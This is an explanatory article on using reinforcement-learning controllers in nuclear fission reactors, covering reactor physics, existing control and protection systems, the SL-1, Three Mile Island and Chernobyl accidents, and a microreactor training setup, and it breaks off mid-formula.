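# Learned Controllers in Nuclear Fission Reactors: Benefits, Failure Modes and Safety Requirements

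## What does controlling a reactor involve, and where would a learned controller act?

A nuclear fission reactor produces heat by splitting heavy atoms, usually uranium, in a chain reaction. In a power station, the heat drives a turbine and a generator. Control means holding the reaction rate steady, changing it when the electricity grid needs more or less power, and carrying heat away from the fuel at all times. Automatic equipment has done much of this work for decades, following rules that engineers wrote. A learned controller is a control program that gets its rule for choosing actions from training instead, usually by trial and error in a simulation. Researchers have proposed such programs for adjusting reactor power and managing the water that cools the fuel.

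### The chain reaction and the water

Each fission releases several neutrons, and some of them split further atoms. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics*, give the condition for a self-sustaining reaction: at least one of the new neutrons must cause another fission. The rest escape from the core or end up in materials that do not split. Engineers write k for the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, and define reactivity as

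ρ = (k − 1) / k

A reactor's power stays constant at zero reactivity, rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative. Reactivity values are small, so engineers often express them in thousandths, written mk. A small share of the neutrons, called delayed neutrons, emerge seconds after fission and make power changes slow enough to control.

Fission releases fast neutrons, but slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235. Most reactors therefore contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons. The moderator is ordinary water, heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen) or graphite. The reaction depends on the moderator, even though the name suggests a brake. *Reactor and Moderator*, a training text on the Canadian CANDU design, calls heavy water essential for fission with natural uranium. The coolant is the fluid that carries heat away from the fuel.

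Light-water reactors, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the most widely used type, use the same ordinary water as both moderator and coolant. If the water drains away, the neutrons stay fast and the chain reaction dies down, but the fuel is left dry. Fuel goes on producing decay heat after the reaction stops, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warns in a staff training chapter, *Pressurized Water Reactor (PWR) Systems*, that this heat is enough to damage fuel if nothing removes it. A controller that let the water run low in such a plant would therefore threaten the cooling of the fuel even as the chain reaction weakened.

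Reactivity also moves without any command. Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulate a small gas-cooled reactor and write the change in reactivity as a sum:

δρ = δρ_d + α_f δT_f + α_m δT_m + α_c δT_c − δρ_X

The controller sets the term δρ_d, here by turning neutron-absorbing drums. The next three terms are feedback from the temperatures of the fuel, the moderator and the coolant, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the design. If the fuel coefficient is negative, as in ordinary power reactors, hotter fuel lowers reactivity, which resists a rise in power.

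The last term is xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. Most of it forms over several hours as iodine-135, a fission product, decays. At steady power, neutrons destroy xenon about as fast as the iodine supplies it. When power drops, the existing iodine keeps decaying but fewer neutrons destroy the xenon, so xenon builds up for hours before it decays away. An operator who lowers power therefore has to add reactivity afterwards to stay at the new level. In a large core, xenon also builds up unevenly, and power can swing slowly from one side to the other while the total stays constant. A controller that responds only to present total power can't detect either effect until it causes an error.

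### What each design adjusts

A pressurized-water reactor keeps its coolant under enough pressure to stay liquid. The hot coolant passes through the tubes of steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water into steam for the turbine. Control rods, which absorb neutrons, make the quicker changes in reactivity. In the Westinghouse plants covered by the NRC training manual *Steam Generator Water Level Control System*, automatic rod control can follow a load change of 5% a minute or a sudden step of 10%. Dissolved boron, another neutron absorber, makes the slower changes. A side circuit draws off about 75 gallons of coolant a minute, cleans it, and returns it with boron added or removed as needed.

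The pressurizer, a tank with water below and steam above, sets the pressure of the whole circuit. When the coolant warms, it expands into this tank and squeezes the steam, so the pressure rises. A spray of cooler water then condenses some of the steam, which lowers the pressure. Electric heaters boil more water when the pressure is too low. The water level in the pressurizer shows whether the circuit has gained or lost water, and the side circuit that handles the boron also keeps that level at its set point.

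These adjustments affect one another. Drawing more steam from the generators cools the reactor's water, and cooler water is denser and slows neutrons better, which raises reactivity. The steam valves can therefore change the core's power even though they are far from it. For this reason, the Westinghouse design includes an interlock, a fixed block on an action, which shuts the valves for dumping surplus steam if the average coolant temperature falls below 540°F.

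In a boiling-water reactor, water boils inside the core and the steam goes straight to the turbine. Steam bubbles slow neutrons less effectively than liquid water does. Pumping water through the core faster sweeps out bubbles and raises power, while pumping it more slowly lowers power, so coolant flow affects power as well as cooling. NRC's *Boiling Water Reactor (BWR) Systems* describes this use of the recirculation pumps alongside control rods that enter from below. According to NRC, the later BWR/5 and BWR/6 models have an additional controller that holds a desired power by varying the core flow. Feedwater replaces the water that leaves as steam and maintains the level in the vessel. The worst pipe break for cooling is in a recirculation line, where it empties the vessel quickly enough to uncover the core.

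CANDU reactors keep the moderator separate from the coolant. The *CANDU 6 Technical Summary* (CANDU 6 Program Team, 2005) describes a tank of cool, low-pressure heavy water, the moderator, crossed by 380 horizontal fuel channels. A separate flow of hot, pressurized heavy water cools the fuel. If the coolant is lost, the moderator remains, so the chain reaction does not die down by itself as it would in a light-water reactor. *Supplement to Accompany Lesson 13 of Reactor Physics Fundamentals* (Groh, 2004), a teaching text on CANDU control, lists rapid loss of liquid coolant to steam among the events that require fast shutdown.

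CANDU reactors use ordinary water, which absorbs neutrons, for moment-to-moment control. The water sits in 14 compartments inside the core, called liquid zones, and a fuller compartment absorbs more neutrons in its part of the core. The zones are ideally 40% full, and around that level they can add or remove about 2 to 3 mk of reactivity. Other controls extend that range. Typically, 21 adjuster rods sit in the core and come out to offset xenon, while four absorber rods sit outside and go in to cut power. Operators can also dissolve boron or gadolinium in the moderator. Over longer periods, the station maintains reactivity by replacing fuel while the reactor runs, in about ten channels a week.

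Microreactors, small units that manufacturers intend for factory production and remote sites, often use control drums. The Holos-Quad design that Tunkle and colleagues model has eight, each a cylinder with a neutron-absorbing layer on one side. Turning the absorber away from the core adds reactivity. For a drum at angle θ they use

ρ_d(θ) = (ρ_max / 2)(1 − cos θ)

where ρ_max is the reactivity gained by a half turn. The effect of one extra degree is proportional to sin θ, so it is greatest at 90° and almost nothing at either end of the travel. A command that barely changes the power from one position can change it sharply from another.

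### Why water level is hard to control and to read

Most of these quantities respond in the expected direction when a valve opens or a rod moves, but the water level in a boiling vessel may not. When the turbine suddenly takes more steam from a steam generator, steam leaves faster than boiling replaces it, and the pressure falls. At the lower pressure, the bubbles in the water expand and more water flashes into steam. The mixture takes up more room, so the indicated level rises while the generator is losing water. Engineers call this swell. The opposite effect, shrink, occurs when steam demand falls. The pressure rises, the bubbles contract, and the indicated level drops although the generator holds no less water than before. Cold feedwater can also cause shrink, because it collapses bubbles before the added water visibly raises the level.

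A controller that used only the level measurement would reduce feedwater during swell, when the steam generator needs more. The Westinghouse design deals with this by also measuring steam flow and feedwater flow. The controller responds immediately to the difference between the two flows, adding feedwater when steam demand rises. A delay unit holds back the misleading level signal until the swell has passed. The controller then uses the level error to make small feedwater adjustments that restore the intended level.

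The effect is regular enough to model. *Experiments on steam generator water level swell and shrinkage* describes tests at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute on equipment one-tenth the size of the steam generators in a 900-megawatt Westinghouse plant. The experimenters opened steam valves in sequence, and a simple calculation of how much steam forms as the pressure falls came close to the water levels they measured. Builders of a training simulator could therefore include swell in it.

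Steam generator water level is difficult to control at low power. *Level control in the steam generator of a nuclear power plant* (Kothare, Mettler and colleagues, 1996) reports that shutdowns caused by water level were common there, because the level's initial wrong-way response is strong and the flow measurements are unreliable. *A new approach to controlling the water level of U-tube steam generators* adds that the bad flow signal forces operators to take over by hand, and that many reactor trips (rapid shutdowns) follow. It proposes a conventional remedy that uses steam pressure instead of the flow signals and moves the level set point to allow for shrink and swell. *Taming the Shrink-Swell Dragon*, an article in the trade magazine Control Global, describes another conventional upgrade, at Maanshan II in Taiwan, which had to handle three steam generators fed by three pumps through one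 shared pipe.

Osgouee (2006), in *Upgrading Steam Generator Level Control Strategy at Nuclear Power Plants*, stresses that too little water in the steam generator leaves the reactor without a way to shed its heat, while too much lets droplets reach the turbine and damage its blades. In the Westinghouse design, the working instruments cover only the top 8 feet of a 64-foot water column. The target, or program level, is 44% of that 8-foot span for most of the power range. The reactor trips if the level falls to 21%, and the turbine trips if it rises to 78%, so the permitted band is only about four and a half feet.

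The level instrument itself can give a false reading. It compares the weight of water in the steam generator with that of a reference column beside it, using the pressure difference between them. If the surrounding building heats up, the water in the reference column becomes less dense, and the instrument reads too high. NRC's *Bulletin 79-21* (1979) ordered operators of pressurized-water plants to check for this error, after Westinghouse reported that it could delay or prevent protective signals. The error is largest after an accident has released heat into the building, when a correct reading matters most. Any kind of controller that relied on this signal alone could then withhold water from a generator that needed it.

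### The PID loop and CANDU's digital regulation

The standard industrial controller is the PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. It takes the error e, the difference between the desired and the measured value, and computes an output u:

u = K_p e + K_i ∫ e dt + K_d (de/dt)

The proportional term responds to the present error. The integral term responds to the sum of past errors, so a small persistent error eventually produces enough action to remove it. The derivative term responds to the error's rate of change and damps the approach to the set point. An engineer chooses the three gains, K_p, K_i and K_d. The steam-generator controller described above omits the derivative term. Tunkle and colleagues say that PID and similar methods dominated earlier work on autonomous reactor control because their stability is well understood and they are widely used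 in industry.

Computers running written rules have regulated CANDU reactors for decades, so software in charge of reactor power is nothing new. Two computers share the duty in the CANDU 6. Each checks itself, and control passes to the standby machine when the first detects a fault. Groh gives the rule for the inlet valve of each liquid zone j:

(valve lift)_j = (bias)_j + (bulk lift) + (differential lift)_j

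The bias is the valve opening at which inflow matches a constant outflow. The bulk lift is the same for all fourteen valves and is proportional to the error in total power. The differential lift is proportional to the gap between one zone's power and the average, and corrects the uneven patterns that xenon produces.

Groh works through a reduction from 90% to 80% of full power. Measured power is above the requested level, so the valves open wider. Water rises in the zones and absorbs more neutrons, the power falls, and the valves close back towards their bias positions as the error shrinks. The zones settle about 5% fuller because they also have to cancel the reactivity that the fuel gains as it cools. Xenon then builds up, and the water levels slowly drop again to hold the power at 80%. The rule needs no separate integral term for total power, because the zones fill or drain for as long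 as an error lasts, so the water level itself integrates the error.

The power error contains a rate as well as a level:

E_p = K_level (P_measured − P_demanded) + K_rate (rate_measured − rate_demanded)

K_rate is typically 0.5. K_level is 1 at high power and falls to 0.2 below 5% of full power, which gives more weight to the rate of change and makes the reactor steadier at low power. The program lowers the demanded power in small steps, at the ramp rate the operator has chosen, instead of feeding the whole 10% step into the formula at once. If certain plant measurements go outside their limits, the same regulating system reduces power gradually (a setback) or drops the absorber rods for a fast reduction (a stepback).

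Engineers can inspect every part of this scheme. They can tell from the formula which way a valve will move for a given error, and roughly how far.

### Control and protection

Everything described so far belongs to the control system, which keeps the plant at its set points in normal operation. A separate protection system shuts the reactor down and starts emergency cooling when measurements reach fixed limits. In the Westinghouse design, four channels measure a quantity such as coolant pressure. If two readings pass the limit, circuit breakers open, the rod drives lose power, and the rods fall into the core. The rods also fall if the system loses electricity, so the most likely kind of failure leads to a shutdown.

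Reactors often have an intermediate limit between normal control and a trip. The same design trips when neutron measurements reach 109% of full power, but it blocks further rod withdrawal at 103% to guard against a rod control fault or an operator's mistake.

The separation is strict but not total in the Westinghouse plants. Some control signals come from protection sensors through isolation amplifiers, which stop an electrical fault on the control side from reaching those sensors. A bad sensor can therefore mislead the control system and also remove one protection channel. According to the NRC manual, the design must then withstand a further independent failure. CANDU goes further, with two shutdown systems, one that drops rods and one that injects a liquid absorber, whose sensors, circuits and devices serve no other equipment.

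Groh warns staff against relying on this protection, and criticises the attitude that "the worst thing that can happen is a trip". Operators who work that way have already given up one layer of defence. The warning applies fairly strongly to a method that learns by trying actions and observing the results, and is one reason such learning takes place in simulators.

### What a learned controller is, and where it could act

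The usual training method is reinforcement learning. At each time step the controller receives a state, a list of numbers such as measured power, demanded power and drum positions. It returns an action, such as a drum rotation or a valve opening. The training program then computes a reward, a score for the result. A designer might use the negative square of the power error, with a further deduction for moving the drums too much. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy, usually written π. Training adjusts the policy to make the expected total

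r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

as large as possible, where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

The method needs a great many trials, so training uses a simulator, a computer model that computes the reactor's next state after each action. Tunkle and colleagues note that running so many trials forces researchers to use simplified reactor models to keep training practical. A policy can learn only the behaviour that its simulator includes, and their model treats the neutron population of the whole core as a single quantity.

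A PID controller is also a rule from measurements to actions, but an engineer sets its few gains and knows what each one does. A learned policy is commonly a neural network with thousands of fitted numbers or more, and no engineer knows what each of them does. It can represent rules that a PID formula cannot, such as adjusting a control drum's movement for its current angle or coordinating several devices at once. Whether it finds a good rule depends partly on its inputs. Plant instruments do not directly measure how much xenon is in the core, or the mass of water in a steam generator when steam bubbles have raised the water level. Designers have to supply enough past measurements, or a separate estimate, for the policy to tell whether a rising level means there is more water.

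How much a learned policy matters to safety depends on how much authority it has. At the lowest level, it only advises. CANDU stations already use conventional software this way. A simulation program helps the fuelling engineer choose which channels to refuel, but the engineer decides. A learned program could likewise suggest a power schedule that allows for xenon.

A learned program with more authority would supervise existing loops. It could change the power set point, the ramp rate or a gain such as K_level, while the written formula continued to control the valves. The loop would still respond to errors in the familiar way, but a badly chosen set point or gain could make it respond badly.

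With direct actuation, the policy replaces the control formula and sends its output to the rod drives, the drum motors or the valves. In the Westinghouse steam generator, it would replace the controller that positions the feedwater valve, and an operator could still switch to manual control. In a CANDU 6, it would set the fourteen zone valves, which take commands only from the control computers, so operators would have to correct a bad zone command by hand with other devices, such as the rods or the dissolved absorbers. Hardware interlocks outside those computers limit how many adjuster rods can leave the core at once, whichever program gives the command.

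## How can a wrong control action become an accident?

A wrong command to a rod, valve or pump can damage fuel by raising its power faster than heat can escape, or by taking away its cooling. A small excess of reactivity or a slow loss of water leaves minutes or hours to correct the mistake, while a large excess of reactivity can destroy a core in a fraction of a second.

### How fast the power rises

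Engineers estimate the speed of a power change with the point kinetics equations, which underlie the single-population model that Tunkle and colleagues use. Their version has six groups of delayed neutrons, but one average group shows the same behaviour:

dn/dt = ((ρ − β) / Λ) n + λC

dC/dt = (β / Λ) n − λC

Here n is the number of neutrons, which is proportional to power. C is the number of precursors, the fission products that each release a delayed neutron when they decay. β is the fraction of neutrons that are delayed, λ is the rate at which precursors decay, and Λ is the average time between neutron generations.

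Take β = 0.0065, λ = 0.08 per second and Λ = 0.00002 seconds, which are reasonable values for a light-water reactor. The prompt neutrons, the 99.35% that appear at the moment of fission, then pass through 50,000 generations a second. A precursor waits 12.5 seconds on average before it decays. If power grows in proportion to e^(ωt), the two equations combine into

ρ = Λω + βω / (ω + λ)

Suppose a controller withdraws a rod slightly too far and adds a reactivity of 0.001. This is less than β, so prompt neutrons can't sustain the chain reaction by themselves and the growth has to wait for the precursors. The term Λω is negligible, which leaves

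ω ≈ λρ / (β − ρ) = (0.08 × 0.001) / 0.0055 ≈ 0.0145 per second

The power therefore grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 69 seconds. If the reactivity arrives all at once, the power also jumps by 18% in the first few hundredths of a second, because the ratio β / (β − ρ) is 1.18. After that jump, an operator or an ordinary control loop has time to detect the rise and put the rod back.

Now suppose the error adds 0.0075. This exceeds β by 0.001, so prompt neutrons sustain the reaction without any help from the precursors. A reactor at or above this threshold is prompt critical. The delayed neutrons arrive too late to matter, and

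ω ≈ (ρ − β) / Λ = 0.001 / 0.00002 = 50 per second

The e-folding time is now 0.02 seconds. The reactivity is 7.5 times larger than in the first case, but the power grows about 3,500 times faster. Unless something reduces the reactivity, the power multiplies by about 150 every tenth of a second. No operator can react in that time, and shutdown rods typically need a second or more to fall into a core.

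Because of this threshold, the amount of reactivity that a controller can add matters more than the number of devices it commands. The liquid zones of a CANDU reactor, for example, can add less than half of the β used here. Draining all fourteen by mistake would cause a serious power rise but would not by itself make the reactor prompt critical. A single rod whose removal adds several times β is much more dangerous to entrust to any controller.

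### Feedback from fuel and steam

Both calculations assume that reactivity stays constant, but in a real core it changes as the core heats up. Negative feedback from the fuel acts first because most of the fission energy is released in the fuel. Hot uranium-238 captures more neutrons without splitting, which reduces reactivity.

If the fuel coefficient is −0.00002 per °C, which is roughly right for uranium oxide in a light-water reactor, a 50°C rise in fuel temperature cancels a reactivity of 0.001. In the first case, the power would then settle at a higher level instead of growing indefinitely.

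In the prompt-critical case, the power peaks once the fuel has warmed by 50°C, because that cancels the 0.001 above β. The fuel absorbs about as much heat again while the power falls from its peak. A standard estimate of the total temperature rise, if no heat leaves the fuel during the burst, is

ΔT ≈ 2(ρ − β) / |α_f| = (2 × 0.001) / 0.00002 = 100°C

Oxide fuel can survive that, but a reactivity of 0.0055 remains, so power climbs again at the slower pace until rods enter the core or the fuel is about 375°C hotter than at the start. The size of the burst depends on how far reactivity exceeds β. An excess of 0.01 would heat the fuel by about 1,000°C in the burst alone.

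Feedback from steam arrives later, because heat has to pass through the fuel's metal cladding into the water. The void coefficient is the change in reactivity per unit change in the fraction of the coolant that is steam. It is negative in light-water power reactors, so extra boiling weakens the chain reaction, but a control action that removes bubbles adds reactivity. For example, shutting a steam valve on a boiling-water reactor raises the pressure, which collapses bubbles in the core and increases power.

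The Soviet RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl, behaves differently because graphite slows its neutrons while ordinary water cools the fuel. When the water boils, the graphite keeps slowing neutrons, but less water is left to absorb them. The International Atomic Energy Agency's revised inquiry report, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), shows that the effect on reactivity depended strongly on the state of the fuel. Losing all the coolant would have lowered reactivity by 2β with a fresh core, but raised it by 4 to 5β with the mixture of fuel present during normal refuelling.

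The later value was +0.0002 to +0.00025 per percentage point of steam, so an increase of ten points would add at least twice the reactivity of the first worked case. Higher power makes more steam, which raises power further unless the fuel's own feedback or the control rods outweigh the effect.

### SL-1: one rod, withdrawn too far

Negative feedback can also act too late. On January 3, 1961, three men were reassembling the control-rod drives of SL-1, a small US Army reactor in Idaho, while it was shut down. According to General Electric's *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation* (1962), investigators later removed the vessel, took the core apart, and found every control rod fully inserted except the central one, which had jammed in its housing, withdrawn 20 inches.

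General Electric estimated that the reactor would have become critical with that rod at 16.7 inches. At 20 inches, the reactivity was about 0.024, between three and four times the β in the worked example. Each inch beyond 16.7 added about 0.007 on average, so roughly one inch of movement would have taken the reactor from barely critical to prompt critical.

Power then grew by a factor of e about every four milliseconds. SL-1 used highly enriched uranium, which contains little uranium-238, so it had little of the fuel feedback described above. Expansion of the fuel plates and the water removed less than half of the added reactivity, so the power could not fall until steam removed more. General Electric inferred from other reactor tests that steam begins to form about three milliseconds after a plate's surface reaches boiling temperature. At SL-1's rate of growth, the power doubled during that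 delay.

The power peaked at about 19,000 megawatts, more than 6,000 times the reactor's rated level according to Atomic Insights' *Accident Consequences*. By then, the centres of the hottest fuel plates had reached their vaporization temperature of 2,060°C, although their outer surfaces had not yet melted. In about a fifth of the core, the plates melted through to the surface.

The nuclear energy released was only 130 megawatt-seconds, equal to 36 kilowatt-hours. Most of the mechanical destruction occurred because the vessel's bolted lid confined the water. Steam drove a seven-foot column of water up into the lid at about 160 feet per second. The impact produced a pressure of about 10,000 pounds per square inch, threw out shield plugs and lifted the vessel nine feet. All three men died. General Electric concluded that the worst mechanical effects would not have occurred in an open-topped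 vessel, and that less than 1% of the energy had gone into moving objects.

About 5% of the fission products left the SL-1 reactor vessel. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *SL-1 Accident Briefing Report* lists about 1,100 curies of fission products and 80 curies of iodine-131. It describes the iodine as not significant because the site was in remote desert.

The evidence suggests that a man lifted the rod by hand, probably to remove a clamp during reassembly. General Electric acknowledged that it lacked proof, but tests showed that a person could pull the rod fast enough. The investigators ruled out chemical explosives and a hydrogen explosion as causes, but could not explain why he raised the rod so far. *Report on the SL-1 Incident* (Nelson, 1961) also records that strips of neutron absorber in the core had been deteriorating and that the rods' shutdown performance had worsened. The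 investigating board did not consider either fault necessarily a direct cause.

According to the Idaho National Laboratory, Atomic Energy Commissioner Robert Wilson said after the SL-1 accident that future designs would not let the movement of one rod make a reactor critical. What is Nuclear's *The SL-1 disaster* adds that later rod drives had mechanisms that limit withdrawal speed. Such limits apply to a learned controller as much as to a person, provided they are built into the equipment and the controller can't change them.

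### Losing the cooling after shutdown

A reactor can also melt after its chain reaction has stopped. In a plant that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat (roughly 1,000 megawatts of electricity), decay heat immediately after shutdown is about 6 to 7% of full power, or 180 to 210 megawatts. An hour later it is about 1.4%, which is still 42 megawatts.

Turning a kilogram of water at its boiling point into steam takes 2.26 megajoules at atmospheric pressure. The rate of boiling is therefore

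180 to 210 MW ÷ 2.26 MJ/kg ≈ 80 to 93 kg per second at shutdown

42 MW ÷ 2.26 MJ/kg ≈ 19 kg per second after one hour

The second figure amounts to about 67 tonnes of water an hour. Water boils away faster at high pressure, because each kilogram needs less heat to become steam, and more slowly when cold replacement water is added, because that water absorbs some heat before it boils. The plant has to condense the steam and return it, or supply new water at about the same rate. Otherwise the water level falls below the top of the fuel, and the uncovered part heats up.

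The zirconium cladding around the fuel reacts quickly with steam above roughly 1,200°C, releasing hydrogen and more heat. Rapid shutdown does not restore missing water, so a controller that manages pumps and valves can still cause a severe accident after the control rods have been inserted.

### Three Mile Island: a high level with too little water

The accident at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania began on March 28, 1979, with an interruption of feedwater. The reactor tripped within seconds. A relief valve on the pressurizer had opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the electric power holding the valve open was off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. It stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

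Emergency injection pumps started automatically and supplied water at high pressure. The President's Commission, which investigated the accident, found that the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. They did so because the pressurizer level looked high. They had been trained to keep the level within its specified range, and they feared that the pressurizer would fill completely and leave no steam to cushion pressure changes.

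The reading was misleading because the level in the pressurizer rose while the circuit as a whole was losing water. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the hot circuit began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer and towards the open valve. This effect is related to swell in a steam generator.

In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons, over a third of the system's capacity, escaped through the valve and the line that draws off coolant for cleaning. The loss averaged 320 gallons a minute. The full injection flow was three times that rate, and the reduced flow was less than a third of it. These figures are consistent with the Commission's conclusion that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the injection alone, even with the valve stuck open.

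The crew's rule was sound as long as the rest of the circuit contained only liquid, because the pressurizer level then indicated how much water was present. A controller that had learned to hold the same level could have made the same cut for the same reason. To avoid it, it would have needed to infer from pressure and temperature that water was boiling outside the pressurizer, and to give that inference priority over the level.

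About half of the core melted, and the reactor never ran again. The heavy containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside. John Kemeny, who chaired the Commission, explained in *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, 1979) that everything that escaped went out through the chimney of the auxiliary building next door. The NRC estimates that people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a small fraction of a year's natural background.

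### Chernobyl: a reactor with no safe margin left

On the night of April 25–26, 1986, the crew at Chernobyl Unit 4 was preparing a test that would power some of the coolant pumps from a turbine as it slowed down. The procedure called for a reactor power of at least 700 megawatts of heat, but the power fell to 30 megawatts during a change between control systems. Soviet experts first blamed an operator for the drop. The IAEA later withdrew that finding because newer accounts described either an unknown cause or a control system malfunction.

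The operators brought the power back up to only about 200 megawatts and decided to run the test anyway. Xenon had built up after hours at reduced power, and they had pulled nearly all the rods out to overcome it. The plant's rules required a margin equivalent to at least 15 inserted rods, and the crew had gone below it. They probably didn't know the margin's value, because the computer needed 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it and had become unreliable.

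The operators thought of this margin mainly as a reserve for balancing power across the core. They did not know that withdrawing the rods also made the void coefficient more positive. The same rods were needed to stop the reaction in an emergency, so by withdrawing them to hold the power steady, the crew made the core's feedback less stable and emergency shutdown less effective.

The instruments gave the crew little warning because, at low power, the crew relied on detectors outside the core. These were all at mid-height, so they could not show how power varied from top to bottom. The upper and lower halves of the core were behaving almost like separate reactors. The IAEA notes that running an RBMK in such conditions could require up to 1,000 manual adjustments an hour. Eight pumps were also sending a large flow of water into the core at close to boiling temperature, so a small disturbance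 could start boiling near the bottom.

The test began at 01:23:04, when the turbine's steam valves closed and four of the eight pumps started to slow down. According to the timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, an operator pressed the shutdown button at 01:23:40. By 01:23:43, the power had passed 530 megawatts and was rising rapidly.

The shutdown rods were slow, taking 18 seconds to enter the core fully, and at first they raised reactivity at the bottom of the core. Each rod had a length of graphite hanging below its absorbing section. When the rod was fully withdrawn, there were 1.25 metres of water below the graphite. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed this neutron-absorbing water out of the bottom of the core before the absorber arrived. At a steady speed through the 7-metre core, the rods would have moved about 1.2 metres in the first three seconds, nearly the length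 of the water column.

Investigators still disagree about what started the runaway. One explanation is that the slowing pumps reduced the flow and caused boiling, and another is that the shutdown rods themselves triggered it. The IAEA thinks the reduced flow probably added some reactivity and the rods were probably decisive. Anatoly Dyatlov, a deputy chief engineer at the plant, rejected the claim about flow in Nuclear Engineering International, arguing that flow fell by only 10% during the 36 seconds and that the automatic regulator compensated without any rise in power.

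If Dyatlov was right, the power reading remained normal until the shutdown began because a controller was holding power steady. A learned controller whose reward depended only on power error would have scored well during those 36 seconds. The danger came from the rod positions, the steam distribution and the effect a shutdown would have, none of which appeared in the total power.

The disabled protection, which early accounts emphasized, probably mattered less. The crew had isolated the emergency cooling system with the chief engineer's permission. The IAEA criticizes how long it stayed isolated but believes this did not affect the accident. The operators had also blocked an automatic trip on the loss of both turbines, as the procedures required at low power. That trip would have inserted the same rods, so it might only have destroyed the reactor earlier. The operators allegedly bypassed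 a third protection, the trip on low water level, but a trip at a lower setting still worked.

Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the fault in the rods in 1983, but nobody had corrected it. For this reason, the IAEA shifted much of the blame from the operators to the design, though it still called critical actions by the crew "most ill judged". A better-trained operator or controller might have stopped the test at 30 megawatts. Once the rods were out, no good control action may have remained, because the normal shutdown procedure added reactivity before reducing it.

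The World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* describes how fuel ruptured and made still more steam, which raised the power further. The space around the core could withstand the rupture of only two fuel channels. Pressure beyond that limit lifted the 2,000-tonne cover plate and broke the remaining channels, and explosions opened the building.

Two workers died within hours, and 28 more people died of acute radiation sickness in the following months. Authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people in 1986, and thousands of people who were children at the time later developed thyroid cancer. About 10^19 becquerels of radioactive material escaped over ten days, more than 200,000 times the fission-product release reported for SL-1.

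### What limits the damage

The Chernobyl accident can fairly be called catastrophic. The reactor had a large core with positive void feedback and faulty shutdown rods, inside a structure too weak to contain the accident. At Three Mile Island, about half of a large core melted, but a strong containment kept the consequences for the public small. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, IAEA analysts believed that a steel-and-concrete containment would have greatly reduced the release at Chernobyl too.

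A containment can still fail if cooling stays off for long enough. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, a tsunami cut the power for cooling after the reactors had shut down, and three cores melted. To cause a similar meltdown at a large light-water plant, a controller would have to withhold water for hours, and the containment would also have to leak or fail for radioactive material to spread widely.

Negative feedback limits a power rise but does not reduce decay heat. If a light-water core loses all its coolant, this feedback makes the chain reaction die down, whereas an RBMK in its 1986 condition could gain 4 to 5β of reactivity. After the Chernobyl accident, Soviet engineers reduced that gain by adding up to 90 fixed absorbers to each core and using more enriched fuel. They also made the shutdown system faster.

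A smaller reactor has less decay heat to remove. A unit that produces 10 megawatts of heat has 1/300 of the decay heat of the 3,000-megawatt example at the same time after shutdown. After an hour, this is 0.14 megawatts, enough to boil about 220 kilograms of water an hour, compared with 67 tonnes for the larger reactor. The stock of short-lived fission products, including iodine-131, is smaller in about the same proportion. The amount of long-lived products depends on the total energy the fuel has produced, so they build up in a microreactor that runs for years without refuelling.

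Passive cooling removes decay heat without powered pumps. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to do this for 72 hours without operator action or outside power. A wrong pump command would therefore have much less effect, as long as the controller could not close the valves the passive system depends on. In very small reactors, heat can flow out through the structure to the surrounding air.

Coated fuel leaves more room for temperature errors. The Holos-Quad described by Tunkle and colleagues uses TRISO fuel, which consists of tiny uranium particles coated in several protective layers. In tests at about 1,600°C, such particles retain nearly all of their fission products. By comparison, US rules limit light-water reactor cladding to about 1,200°C in a loss-of-coolant accident. The Holos-Quad also has separate shutdown rods and divides its fuel among four modules, none of which can sustain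 a chain reaction alone.

Reactors that run at very low power have almost no cooling problem. A research reactor running at 100 watts produces about 7 watts of decay heat when it shuts down, so its fuel can't melt from lost cooling. But a low power rating doesn't limit how high the power can go in a reactivity accident. SL-1 was rated at only about 3 megawatts and reached 19,000 megawatts. A low-power reactor is safe from such a burst only if its controls can't add much more reactivity than β, or if feedback in the fuel ends the burst before it does damage.

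## How are learned controllers trained, and how have they performed?

Most of the evidence on learned reactor controllers comes from simulators. In simulations, a learned policy has followed the requested power more closely than a PID controller during short power changes, but the PID controller was about 40 times more accurate over several hours. In a test announced in July 2026, a learned controller made small power corrections on a real research reactor.

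### Setting up the training problem

Tunkle and colleagues describe each step for the Holos-Quad microreactor, which produces 22 megawatts of heat. Their plant model combines the point kinetics equations with one average temperature each for the fuel, the graphite moderator and the helium coolant, and it also tracks iodine and xenon. The fuel temperature, for example, follows

m_f c_f (dT_f/dt) = q P_r n − K_fm (T_f − T_m)

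The left side is the rate at which the fuel stores heat. On the right, q P_r n is the heat that fission deposits in the fuel, which is 96% of the total, and the last term is the heat that flows from the fuel into the moderator. Warming the fuel and the moderator by 10°C each lowers reactivity by about 0.00066, roughly a seventh of this reactor's β of 0.0048. The helium flow is constant and the helium's temperature doesn't affect reactivity, so the controller acts only through the drums.

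Once per simulated second, the policy receives the current power, the power one second earlier, the target power for one second later, and the drum angle. The policy has no memory, so it needs the earlier reading to determine whether power is rising or falling. It does not receive temperatures or the amount of xenon. It outputs a drum speed of up to 0.5 degrees per second in either direction.

The reward for each second is

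r = 2 − |p − p*|

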